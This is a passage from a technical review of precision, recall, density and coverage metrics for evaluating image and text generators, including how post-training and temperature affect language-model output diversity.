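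The 2019 scores have no such simple formula, and they can be far from 1 even when both sets of samples come from the same distribution. Sykes and colleagues generated two sets of 40,000 images with Stable Diffusion, using the same prompt, "a beautiful landscape with mountains and rivers". The ball method gave a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, while Coverage and its counterpart for precision both gave 0.97.

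Density has a different fault in that it can exceed 1. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) compared 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10. ResFlow had the highest Density, 2.47, while three diffusion models, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion, had about 0.65. Of the balls around the 50,000 real photographs, 48,373 contained no ResFlow image, but four contained more than 10,000 each. These four were centred on photographs of a mostly grey ship, a cat on an object of the same colour, a horse that seemed to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand.

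### Softer and clipped supports

Later methods limit the influence of outliers in other ways. *Alpha-precision* and *beta-recall* use one large ball for the real sample and another for the generated sample. A network first learns an embedding that gathers the real data into a sphere. Alpha-precision measures the share of generated outputs that fall in the smallest ball holding, say, the central 60% of the real data. If the distributions match, that share should also be 60%, and the final score averages the departures over all such percentages. Beta-recall uses a ball around the central share of the generated outputs and counts the real examples that are close to an output in that ball. Both scores depend on how well the network preserves differences between outputs when it maps them into a sphere.

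Probabilistic precision and recall give all the balls in a sample the same radius, 1.2 times the average distance to the k-th neighbour. Membership in a ball falls steadily from 1 at its centre to 0 at its edge, and the score for an output is the probability that at least one ball contains it.

Salvy and colleagues kept the balls of Density and Coverage but capped what any one of them can contribute. Before calibration, their two scores are:

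$$\text{Clipped Density: } \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min\Big(\frac{a_j}{k},\, 1\Big), \qquad \text{Clipped Coverage: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\Big(\frac{b_i}{k},\, 1\Big)$$

Here a_j is the number of reference balls that contain the generated output y_j, after any ball larger than the median is shrunk to the median radius, and b_i is the number of generated outputs in the full-sized ball around x_i. A reference example therefore needs k outputs in its ball to count as fully covered, whereas Coverage requires only one.

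For the reference sample with the oddity at 14, and k = 2 throughout, the methods give these scores:

| Method | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Balls of 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| Density and Coverage | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, uncalibrated | 0 | 0.2 |

The median radius is 2, so the oddity's ball shrinks to the range 12 to 16. No generated output falls in that range, and Clipped Density is 0. For ResFlow, clipping lowers the score from 2.47 to 0.00.

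### Calibrating the scores

Salvy and colleagues wanted a score of 0.7 on any dataset to mean that a sample is as good as one made up of 70% real examples and 30% junk. For Clipped Density, they divide by the score the real data get when compared with themselves. For Clipped Coverage, they calculate the expected score for every possible share of junk, then find the share that matches the observed score.

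To test this, they split CIFAR-10 into two halves, treated one half as generated, and gradually replaced its pictures with noise images. Both clipped scores fell linearly, as intended. Most other quality scores did too, but no other coverage score did. The result held on ten subsets of ImageNet with 50,000 images per set.

Salvy and colleagues ran three further tests of whether the scores change only when they should. First, they replaced the same share of both halves with noise. The scores should have stayed near their maximum, but alpha-precision and the probabilistic scores drifted. Next, they removed all but one class from the "generated" half. Every picture was still real, so the quality scores should have stayed high, but two fell. Finally, they moved one Gaussian gradually past another, with one outlier in each sample. The scores should have dropped equally on both sides, but the 2019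 scores and Density did not. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage passed all three tests.

The calibration is an advance, but its unit is odd. The best generators for CIFAR-10 score about 0.4, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The two sets are equivalent only in how many nearest-neighbour balls they reach. The bad samples in the tests were pure noise, and a viewer would be unlikely to judge a set of mostly noise as good as a modern generator's output.

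A perfect score also needs careful interpretation. The image generator DiT-XL-2 gets a Clipped Density of 1.00 on ImageNet when it is guided to follow its class labels closely. Without the final cap it would score roughly 1.6, which means that its images are more typical, by this measure, than real photographs. This happens because guidance makes the generator avoid unusual images and keep to regions where real photographs are dense.

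Salvy and colleagues also compared their scores with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. The correlations were above 0.8 on three datasets but not significant on a fourth, a dataset of faces. These results support Clipped Density more than Clipped Coverage, because people who judge images one at a time can't see which images are missing. Clipped Coverage probably correlates with their judgments because generators that make good images also tend to make varied ones.

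### Two spheres

Another problem appears when embeddings have many dimensions, and clipping outliers does not help with it. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) illustrates it with a reference distribution spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and a model distribution spread over the surface of a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre. The surfaces never touch, so precision and recall should both be low unless the radii are nearly equal.

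In two or three dimensions they are. In hundreds of dimensions, two random points on a sphere nearly always lie in almost perpendicular directions from the centre. If the reference sphere has a radius of 1, Pythagoras's theorem puts any two of its points about √2, or 1.41, apart, so each ball has a radius of about 1.41. A point on a model sphere of radius s is about √(1 + s²) from every reference point. The consequences for a much smaller and a slightly larger model sphere are:

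| Radius of the model's sphere | Distance to reference points | Radius of reference balls | Radius of model balls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 0 | 1 |

The model at half the radius appears to have perfect quality, and the one just outside the reference appears to have none. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved that, as the number of dimensions grows, precision tends to 1 for any continuous distribution inside the sphere and to 0 for any outside it, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimensions. With unlimited samples, the balls would shrink onto the surface and the problem would disappear.

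Points drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions lie close to a sphere, though real embeddings do not form a perfect one. To test whether photographs behave the same way, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed changed the contrast of real pictures and treated the results as a model's output. Washed-out pictures with 40% of the normal contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones. Over-exposed pictures with double the contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although both sets had the same variety of subjects.

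This casts some doubt on the trade-off between quality and coverage that many experiments report. A setting that moves a model's embeddings towards their centre will raise precision and lower recall, whether or not any image improves. Truncation pulls inputs towards an average, so this geometric effect may account for part of the StyleGAN result, though the faces did visibly improve.

As a remedy, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proposed reversing the test to check whether a generated output's own ball contains a reference example, rather than whether the output lies in a reference ball. The reversed test errs in the opposite direction, so they take the lower of the two results as *symmetric precision*. *Symmetric recall* is the lower of recall and Coverage. In the contrast experiment, these scores stayed below 0.5 for both washed-out and over-exposed pictures.

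### How many samples are enough

Sykes and colleagues replaced the trained classifier of Simon and colleagues with a vote among the k nearest samples. They proved that the resulting estimates approach the true curve on average as the sample size N grows, under two conditions. First, k must grow with N, but more slowly. A common choice that meets this condition is √N, which is 100 for 10,000 samples, far more than the usual k of 3 or 5. Second, the samples used for the vote must be separate from those used to measure the errors.

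This says nothing about how quickly the estimate improves. For a related method and smooth distributions without heavy tails, they showed that the error is at most proportional to

$$N^{-1/(d+2)}$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Halving this limit takes 2^(d+2) times as many samples. With two dimensions that is 16 times as many, and with 64 it is about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as many. VGG-16 embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. The formula gives only an upper limit, so real errors may be smaller, and Sykes and colleagues have not yet shown that no method can do better.

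They also measured the errors in a case where they could calculate the true curve. They fitted Gaussians to the embeddings of real faces and of StyleGAN's faces, calculated the exact curve between the Gaussians, and estimated it from samples. They scored each estimate by how much the area under its curve overlapped with the area under the true curve, with 1 for a perfect match. The voting method scored about 0.9 when they kept two dimensions of the embedding and about 0.3 when they kept 50.

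The 2019 method, extended to a full curve, did best in that test because it tends to give low scores regardless of the true overlap. The two Gaussians barely overlap in high dimensions, so the true curve is close to zero. When Sykes and colleagues compared a distribution with itself, the same tendency made the method much worse than the others. They concluded that no method was best overall.

Such differences can reverse the conclusion about a model's main fault. Sykes and colleagues generated 40,000 images with the prompt "butterfly" as a reference and another 40,000 with "blue butterfly" as the model's output. Most colours are missing from the output, so one would expect mainly a loss of recall. The 2019 method gave a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.21, suggesting that the main fault was poor coverage. Coverage and its counterpart gave a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.42, suggesting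 poor quality instead. Both conclusions have some support, because the blue butterflies varied less in colour and pose but also had coloured backgrounds, while most of the blue ones in the reference were on white.

### Checks with known answers

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that all current measures of this kind are flawed. It collects faults that others had reported and turns them into a common set of tests. Each of the 14 tests compares two simple distributions that differ in one controlled way, so the right behaviour is known in advance. For instance, one test removes nine of ten clusters from the model's distribution, and another adds a single outlier. A program checks whether a score moves in the right direction, comes within 0.05 of the value it should have in extreme cases, and meets a few other requirements. This gives 30 results for each score.

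Räisä and colleagues tested six pairs of scores. One of them, Precision Cover and Recall Cover, resembles Coverage but requires several points in a ball instead of one. Salvy and colleagues later ran Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage through the same tests with the original code. Adding up the published results gives:

| Pair of scores | Passes for quality, of 30 | Passes for coverage, of 30 |
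|---|---|---|
| Balls of 2019 | 11 | 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Alpha-precision and beta-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |
| Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage | 19 | 14 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because some tests overlap and seven results changed when Salvy and colleagues repeated them with different random numbers. Even so, the clipped scores barely improve on Density and Coverage in these tests. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of Clipped Coverage's failures. In two, it scored 0.947 and 0.941, just below the 0.95 needed to pass. In the other two, it fell when the model produced new clusters. They consider this drop correct, because fewer outputs were then left for the real clusters.

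Every score failed some of the tests, including the clipped ones. In one test, two Gaussians are six standard deviations apart in one dimension and identical in up to 1,000 others. They hardly overlap, so all scores should be near zero, but the identical dimensions hide the difference. In another, two cubes share exactly 20% of their volume, and no score settled near 0.2 in every version tested. No score was stable by 1,000 examples when both samples grew together, and many were still changing at around 10,000. A third test compares a continuous distribution with a copy rounded to whole numbers, which matters for tables in which ages or counts must be integers. Most failures on this test occurred only when the rounding was very fine.

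Räisä and colleagues concluded that none of the six pairs can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. In some tests, an alpha-precision of 0.5 was the best possible result with 64 dimensions but a sign of bad data with fewer dimensions. Density reached about 200 in some tests where identical distributions would have scored 1. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage were designed to give scores that are meaningful in absolute terms, but they also missed the required values in several extreme cases.

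Räisä and colleagues defend such tests against the objection that they are unrealistic because real data look nothing like cubes and Gaussians. They argue that simple distributions let researchers isolate one fault and know the right answer, and that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several faults may occur together. They accept that an imperfect score can be useful, and ask only that people know which faults could affect their own case.

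The reply is convincing for the tests in which the right answer is beyond dispute, but in others the answer depends on the definition. When two Gaussians move far apart, the tests require every score to fall to zero. By the exact definition, support precision and recall remain 1 at any distance, and Sykes and colleagues insist on that value. The tests are instead asking for a measure closer to the middle of the precision-recall curve, which does fall to zero. Most users probably want such a measure, but a ball method can pass these tests only by failing to estimate the support.

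It is unclear how the measures proposed in 2026 would perform on these tests. The experiment in *CADMA* that emptied six of seven clusters resembles one of the tests, but covers only that fault. Wang and colleagues tried their scores for text mainly on synthetic datasets, and say their work does not solve the fragility that others have found in measures for open-ended text.

### What the embedding decides

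All these methods measure distances in an embedding, so they treat two outputs at the same point as identical. Suppose an embedding mapped answers A and C in the chatbot example to the same point. People give A or C with probability 0.6, and the chatbot gives A with probability 0.6. The chatbot's support recall would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, though it still never gives C. At λ = 1, precision and recall would both rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Merging outputs never lowers the exact scores, so a cruder embedding makes every model look at least as good.

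Some merging is desirable. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that an embedding that kept more of each image's exact layout worked considerably worse. Even 50,000 photographs rarely include two with nearly the same layout, so hardly anything would have counted as a match. They chose a later layer of VGG-16, where images with similar content lie close together. But in the butterfly experiment, an embedding that ignored colour would have hidden the most obvious difference between the two sets.

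Most image embeddings come from networks trained on ImageNet. Naeem and colleagues found that these embeddings behave oddly on images unlike ImageNet's photographs, such as handwritten digits or pictures of sound waves, and they recommend a network with random, untrained weights for such data. Sykes and colleagues found that a random VGG-16 gave very similar results to trained networks even for StyleGAN's faces. This suggests that the choice of network mattered little in that experiment, but also that the scores may have depended largely on general features, such as colour and texture, which a network can pick up without having learned what a face is.

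For modern generators, many researchers have moved from Inception to DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* cites a 2023 comparison that found Inception's embeddings agreed poorly with human judgements and recommended DINOv2 instead. Salvy and colleagues followed that advice, but they regard the choice of embedding as an open question. People's judgements of realism can be used to test whether an embedding detects distorted faces, but not to decide which differences between two good images should count as variety, because that depends on what the images are for.

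## What the measures have found about language models

Neural networks can embed text as well as images, so researchers could apply the same methods to language models with few changes. An early paper, *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), again used a single number, this time to compare text by people with text from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The number was meant to reflect two errors: producing text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and failing to produce text that people do write.

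They started from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs x drawn from P, and it is infinite if P contains anything that Q never produces. The chatbot in the earlier example never gives answers C and D, which people do give, so the divergence is infinite. It would still be infinite if people gave those answers once in a million times. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compared each distribution with a mixture of the two:

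$$R_w = wP + (1-w)Q, \qquad \text{point on the curve: } \Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert R_w)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert R_w)}\Big)$$

Here w is the weight of the reference in the mixture, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The first number falls as the model produces more text unlike human writing, so it behaves like precision. The second falls as the model misses more of what people write, so it behaves like recall. With w = 0.5 and c = 1, the chatbot gets 0.82 and 0.84. Varying w from 0 to 1 traces a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical.

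Pillutla and colleagues estimated the curve by embedding the texts with GPT-2, sorting them into clusters and counting the human-written and generated texts in each cluster, much as Sajjadi and colleagues had done for images. MAUVE agreed better with people's judgments of quality than earlier measures did. It also gave higher scores to larger models and to nucleus sampling, which discards unlikely words by drawing each word from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

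For one small model that writes news articles, the curve showed that nucleus sampling slightly reduced the first error but increased the second. The area under the curve cannot show this trade-off.

### Precision and recall for text

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, reported the two scores separately. They adapted the ball method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had developed for images:

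1. Draw 4,000 texts from the reference and 4,000 from the model.
2. Embed each text with the last layer of GPT-2 Large.
3. Apply principal component analysis to all 8,000 embeddings together. This finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Keep enough of them to account for 90% of the variance.
4. Draw a ball around each point that reaches its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same sample, and compute precision and recall from the balls as for images.

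The study used 4,000 texts because, in a trial with one chatbot, precision and recall both levelled off at about 3,000. Using a different random set of reference texts changed precision by about 0.02, so the study recommends using the same set for every model. Scores from five other embedding models correlated with those from GPT-2 Large at 0.67 to 0.99. The choice of embedding therefore affects the scores, but it would probably not reverse a large difference between two models.

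In a test with news articles, estimated precision and recall clearly separated two simulated models that had almost the same MAUVE score. The reference contained articles on world news and sport. One model produced only world news, and the other produced equal numbers of articles on world news, sport, business and science. If no two topics overlap, the exact precision and recall are 1 and 0.5 for the first model, and 0.5 and 1 for the second.

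The world-news set is half of the reference, just as the reference is half of the four-topic set, so the two curves are mirror images and have the same area. Le Bronnec and colleagues argue that the MAUVE curve itself is also less informative than the precision-recall curve. When they summarised the MAUVE curve with the F-scores that Sajjadi and colleagues had used, the recall-weighted score did not reflect the missing topics.

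### Base models and chatbots in 2024

Le Bronnec and colleagues then compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with instruction-tuned models, which have also been trained to follow requests. Most of the models belonged to the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B families of 2023. They are far weaker than today's models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

In the main experiment, each model received the first ten words of a web page and continued the text. The reference was WebText, a collection of such pages. The instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the base models they came from. MAUVE showed no clear difference between the two groups. Larger models had higher recall.

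Each Llama 2 chatbot used the same settings as its base model, so the settings do not explain that difference. Comparisons between families are less reliable because the settings differed. For example, the experimenters ran Llama 2 at its developer's default temperature of 0.6, but ran Pythia, an older family for which they found no recommended settings, at 1.0.

Higher precision here means that more of a model's texts resemble web pages, which does not necessarily make them better written. Some of the gain may also come from the geometric effect that Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed described, in which precision rises and recall falls as embeddings move towards the centre of the reference. A chatbot that always writes in a typical style could produce this effect.

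A second experiment used 6,637 biographical summaries from highly rated Wikipedia articles. The models wrote similar biographies from prompts with varying numbers of examples. More examples raised the precision of both the base and the instruction-tuned models. They also restored much of the instruction-tuned models' recall, though it levelled off below that of the base models. The instruction-tuned models could therefore still produce at least some of the missing variety when given a more varied prompt.

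To check what the scores measured, Le Bronnec and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to rate the biographies. Precision correlated with its quality ratings, and recall with its ratings of variety in batches of ten. The quality result covers only the base models, because the instruction-tuned ones all got high ratings. It therefore does not show that precision can rank good chatbots. The researchers call this a "mock" human evaluation and say the relationship with real human judgments needs more study.

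### Why the exact recall of a language model is uninformative

A language model's support recall is 1 for any reference, unless its settings cut off unlikely words, because it gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability above zero, though it may be tiny. The model first assigns each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, all of which are positive.

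Changing the temperature does not improve a language model's support recall. At temperature t, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Positive probabilities stay positive, so the support, which is the set of texts the model can produce, stays the same. Support precision does change, because it depends on how much probability the model gives to acceptable text.

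Nucleus sampling is an exception because it sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Suppose it discards tokens with a combined probability of 10% at every step, and people use those tokens 10% of the time. A human text of 100 tokens then has only about a 0.003% chance of containing none of them, so support recall would fall from 1 to almost 0, though most readers would notice little difference in the model's outputs.

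The estimates of Le Bronnec and colleagues avoid both extremes because they do not follow the definition closely. Texts with negligible probability will not appear among 4,000 samples, so they do not contribute to the estimated support. Wang and colleagues point out that the method responds to differences in probability, although the definition does not. This makes the scores more useful, but it also means they can't be used to determine how temperature affects recall in principle. That requires comparing probabilities as well as supports, as the precision-recall curve does.

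### Why a higher temperature can lower recall

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) used the curve to study temperature. They proved an upper limit on every point of it:

$$\alpha_\lambda \le \frac{|\mathrm{supp}\,P|}{V^L}\,e^{ZL/t}, \qquad \beta_\lambda \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{|\mathrm{supp}\,P|}{V^L}\,e^{ZL/t}$$

As before, α is precision, β is recall, and λ sets the point on the curve. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L is the length of the text in tokens, and |supp P| is the number of acceptable texts of that length. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, which Verine and colleagues call the sparsity of the reference. Z is the largest gap between the model's scores for any two tokens at the same step.

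The proof uses the fact that, at temperature t, no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V, so no text of L tokens can have a probability above e^(ZL/t)/V^L. Adding this up over all acceptable texts gives the limit on precision, and dividing by λ gives the limit on recall. As t grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the model draws tokens uniformly at random. Its precision is then at most the share of random sequences that are acceptable. If 1% of tokens are acceptable at each step, that share is 1 in 10,000 for a text of two tokens.

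The limit is not very informative at the temperatures people actually use. With 1% of tokens acceptable and a gap of Z = 20, it drops below 1 only when the temperature exceeds 4.3. Verine and colleagues therefore also analysed an artificial case in which the model is perfect except at two steps. It uses some acceptable tokens too rarely at one step and gives some probability to unacceptable tokens at the other.

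Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, of which 20 are acceptable and equally common in the reference. At the first flawed step, the model gives half of the acceptable tokens 0.55 times their proper probability and the other half 1.45 times. At the second, it gives the 80 unacceptable tokens a total probability of 0.15. Raising the temperature has these effects:

| Temperature | Rare acceptable tokens, relative to their proper probability | Total probability of unacceptable tokens | Recall at λ = 1 |
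|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

A higher temperature makes the model use the rare tokens more often, which helps recall. But it also gives more probability to the unacceptable tokens, and a text that contains one counts toward neither precision nor recall. As the temperature increases, recall rises slightly and then falls. Verine and colleagues proved that, in the general version of this case, recall must eventually fall if the acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary or if the model is already close to the reference.

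Real texts are hundreds of tokens long, so small errors accumulate. If 1% of a model's tokens are unacceptable, 37% of its 100-token texts contain no unacceptable tokens. If a higher temperature doubles the rate to 2%, that share falls to 13%. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes the same problem in models after post-training. Most of the probability is on a few valid tokens, and the rest is spread over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. A temperature high enough for the model to sample the remaining valid tokens also makes it sample invalid ones.

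Verine and colleagues estimated how many tokens are acceptable by counting those that made up the top 90% of a strong model's probability. These were 0.03% of the vocabulary for programming problems and 3.9% for stories. With a 99% cut-off, the figures rose to 8.1% and 24.9%. The reference is therefore sparse, but how sparse depends heavily on the cut-off.

They then varied the temperature in three tasks. In the simplest, a small model wrote two numbers and their product modulo 97 (the remainder after dividing by 97). The exact reference is known for this task, so they needed no embedding. As the temperature increased, recall rose at first, then fell to zero. For stories and programming problems, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Lower temperatures usually raised precision and reduced recall.

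The evidence from programming is weaker than that from the other tasks. "Precision" there meant the share of programs that were correct, and "recall" meant the increase in the share of problems solved when the model had 100 attempts instead of one. A model that solved every problem on the first attempt would therefore have a recall of zero.

### Training for recall

Lowering the temperature can raise precision, but raising the temperature does not reliably increase recall. Verine and colleagues concluded that developers should train a model for recall, then lower the temperature if they need more precision. They trained for recall by changing the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

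The standard loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to the next token of a training text. Several existing variants put more weight on tokens that already have a high probability. One of them, GOLD, multiplies each token's penalty by the square root of its current probability. Verine and colleagues showed that such variants favour precision. Their own loss, *c-Div*, can instead put more weight on unlikely tokens by multiplying each penalty by the token's probability to the power −0.4. A token with a probability of 0.01 then gets a weight of 6.3, compared with 1.3 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Another loss, *λ-PR*, targets a chosen point on the precision-recall curve and ignores tokens whose probability is already high enough.

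They trained three models on stories from an online forum and measured the results with the text pipeline:

| Model | Loss | Precision, % | Recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Standard | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 1B | GOLD | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 1B | c-Div | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 1B | λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 77.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | λ-PR | 59.9 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 83.3 | 4.4 |
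| Llama 3.1 8B | λ-PR | 57.1 | 26.9 |

For OLMo, λ-PR raised recall by about two fifths and barely lowered precision. The two Llama models gained more recall but lost much of their precision. Adjusting the temperature afterwards improved the trade-off between the two measures. On simple programming tasks, for example, OLMo's best recall was 0.47 with the standard loss, at a precision of 0.20, and 0.50 with c-Div, at a precision of 0.21. This gain is small, and Verine and colleagues add that the new losses can be less stable in training.

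A later comparison was less favourable. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used λ-PR to train six models on examples of good answers. They measured variety by how many words and phrases a model's answers to one prompt share, on a scale where lower scores mean more variety. Another language model rated quality from 0 to 5. For short stories by a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, the results were:

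| Training | Shared wording | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Standard loss | 22.5 | 4.8 |
| λ-PR | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 |

The standard loss made the stories better and more alike, as it did for nearly every other model and task. With λ-PR, the stories shared less wording than the base model's, but Klypa and Cherednichenko judged their quality too low to be usable. Like λ-PR, their own loss, TOFU, gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns too little probability, but it limits the largest weights. It kept nearly all of the base model's variety and most of the standard loss's gain in quality.

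The low overlap under λ-PR does not necessarily indicate good coverage, because a model that outputs random words gets a perfect overlap score, as Le Bronnec and colleagues had noted. Random words would not score well on recall, because no human text would lie near them. Still, both studies found the same main drawback, since λ-PR also reduced the precision of both Llama models in the original experiments.

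### Post-training in newer models

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven et al., 2025) repeated the comparison of base and instruction-tuned models with five newer open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The reference set was 2,650 human stories, 50 for each of 53 prompts. Each model received the prompt and the first 20 tokens of a human story, because base models otherwise often wrote something other than a story. Instruction tuning again raised precision and lowered recall.

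This time MAUVE fell as well. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of variety only because the other measures indicated one, since worse writing could equally have caused a low MAUVE score.

Two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, have public versions from each stage of post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In the next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. OLMo 2 also went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Recall fell most at the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

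*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the same stages without human texts or embeddings. The experimenters asked models to draw from distributions with known probabilities and computed the total variation distance between the target and the results. One minus that distance is the precision, and also the recall, at λ = 1:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from target | Precision and recall at λ = 1 |
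|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | 0.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 0.411 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.56 |

Reinforcement learning again made the smallest difference, but here supervised fine-tuning did almost as much damage as DPO. Drawing from a stated distribution is a narrow skill, so these results may not apply to stories. But they rule out a flawed embedding as the only reason post-training appears to narrow outputs. Other kinds of measurement also suggest that the narrowing is real. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), for instance, reports that post-training typically divides the effective number of choices at each step by two to five.

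The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model and the task. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) tested agents that solve problems with tools. It found that, given many attempts at each problem, the largest models tested could solve a narrower range of problems after post-training, while the smallest could solve a wider range.

Lost variety also has sources other than post-training. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared three families of older open models with the texts they had learned from. Each model was given the first few tokens of a passage and wrote the next two to four. A measure of the effective number of distinct continuations was 8% to 12% lower for the models than for the original texts, even when the models sampled from their full probabilities. The gap was larger with nucleus sampling, and larger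 still when the models always chose the most likely token. These continuations are too short to show much about whether a model would miss whole kinds of story.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tried to recover some variety without further training. Their method, conformative decoding, averages the logarithms of the probabilities from the instruction-tuned model and its base model. If the tuned model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two names for a character, and the base model assigns 0.3 and 0.7, the combined probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43. To prevent nonsense, the method considers only tokens that pass nucleus sampling in the tuned model.

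Recall rose for all five models, and precision held steady or improved slightly. The gains were modest, partly because the base model cannot restore a token that the tuned model has already excluded. The method also requires running both models at once, which is possible only with access to the base model.

### No measurements of frontier models

No published study appears to apply these precision and recall measures to the outputs of the most capable current models. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour measure to assess how much of the range of human responses models cover, but it tests only five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

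Wang and colleagues studied datasets of school maths problems that GPT-4.1 had rewritten from existing ones and GPT-5.2 had solved. They controlled the variety by limiting how many original problems GPT-4.1 saw. In the narrowest of the seven datasets, all the new problems were variants of 0.1% of the originals. A small Llama model learned more from the more varied datasets, and its test accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the datasets' diversity scores. Fidelity, their counterpart of precision, had no significant correlation with accuracy. This is good evidence that the diversity score detects differences that matter for training, but it does not show how varied GPT-4.1's problems would have been without the limits.

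The method would be easy to apply to a frontier model, since a few thousand outputs are enough. But outside researchers could not repeat the comparison of a model before and after post-training unless the developer released the base model. They would also need a suitable collection of human texts. Peeperkorn and colleagues used stories collected in 2018 because newer text free of AI output has become hard to find. If the collection included stories written by the models being tested, it would overstate those models' recall.

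## Choosing a reference when none is given

Anyone who wanted to score a frontier model's essays, business plans or advice would first have to decide what to compare them with. For these tasks, no collection of examples has the standing that MNIST has for digits. An evaluator can always pick a collection and compute precision and recall, but the two numbers measure quality and coverage only if four premises hold:

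1. There is a reference distribution whose support is the set of acceptable outputs.
2. Evaluators can draw samples from it.
3. An output that lies close to an acceptable one in the embedding is acceptable too.
4. The model distribution is fixed.

If the support of the reference distribution P is the set S of acceptable outputs, precision is Q(S), the probability that an output from the model's distribution Q is acceptable. Recall is the share of acceptable outputs that the model can produce, weighted by how often each occurs in the reference. Evaluators can estimate both with samples and a faithful embedding, and the results still apply after the test if Q stays fixed.

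An embedding can place good and bad outputs close together, which makes the scores unreliable even if the reference is perfect. For tasks such as programming, a test of correctness can define S. For open-ended tasks, the main difficulty is finding a reference whose support even roughly matches S.

### How the scores depend on the reference

One can test the premise about the reference by replacing one reasonable collection with another. If both have support S, precision should stay the same.

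Take the first chatbot from the earlier example, which gives answer A 60% of the time and B and E 20% each. People give A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its support scores against five references are:

| Reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| People's answers after editors keep only A | 0.6 | 1 |
| People's answers after editors keep only C and D | 0 | 0 |
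| Another chatbot, which gives A and E equally often | 0.8 | 1 |
| An equal mixture of people's answers and the other chatbot's | 1 | 0.85 |

Narrowing a reference cannot raise support precision, because every output in the smaller support is also in the larger one. Recall usually rises, since a narrower range is easier to cover. But recall falls if the editors remove mostly answers that the model gives, as they do when they keep only C and D.

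Mixing the other chatbot's answers into the reference raises precision to 1, because E now counts as acceptable. If E is a mistake that both chatbots make, the higher precision does not reflect higher quality.

Collections of human work include poor work, so precision measured against them can count poor outputs as good. Professional references also have limits. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that human translations are no longer the best, and some standard metrics scored references with swapped names above clean ones.

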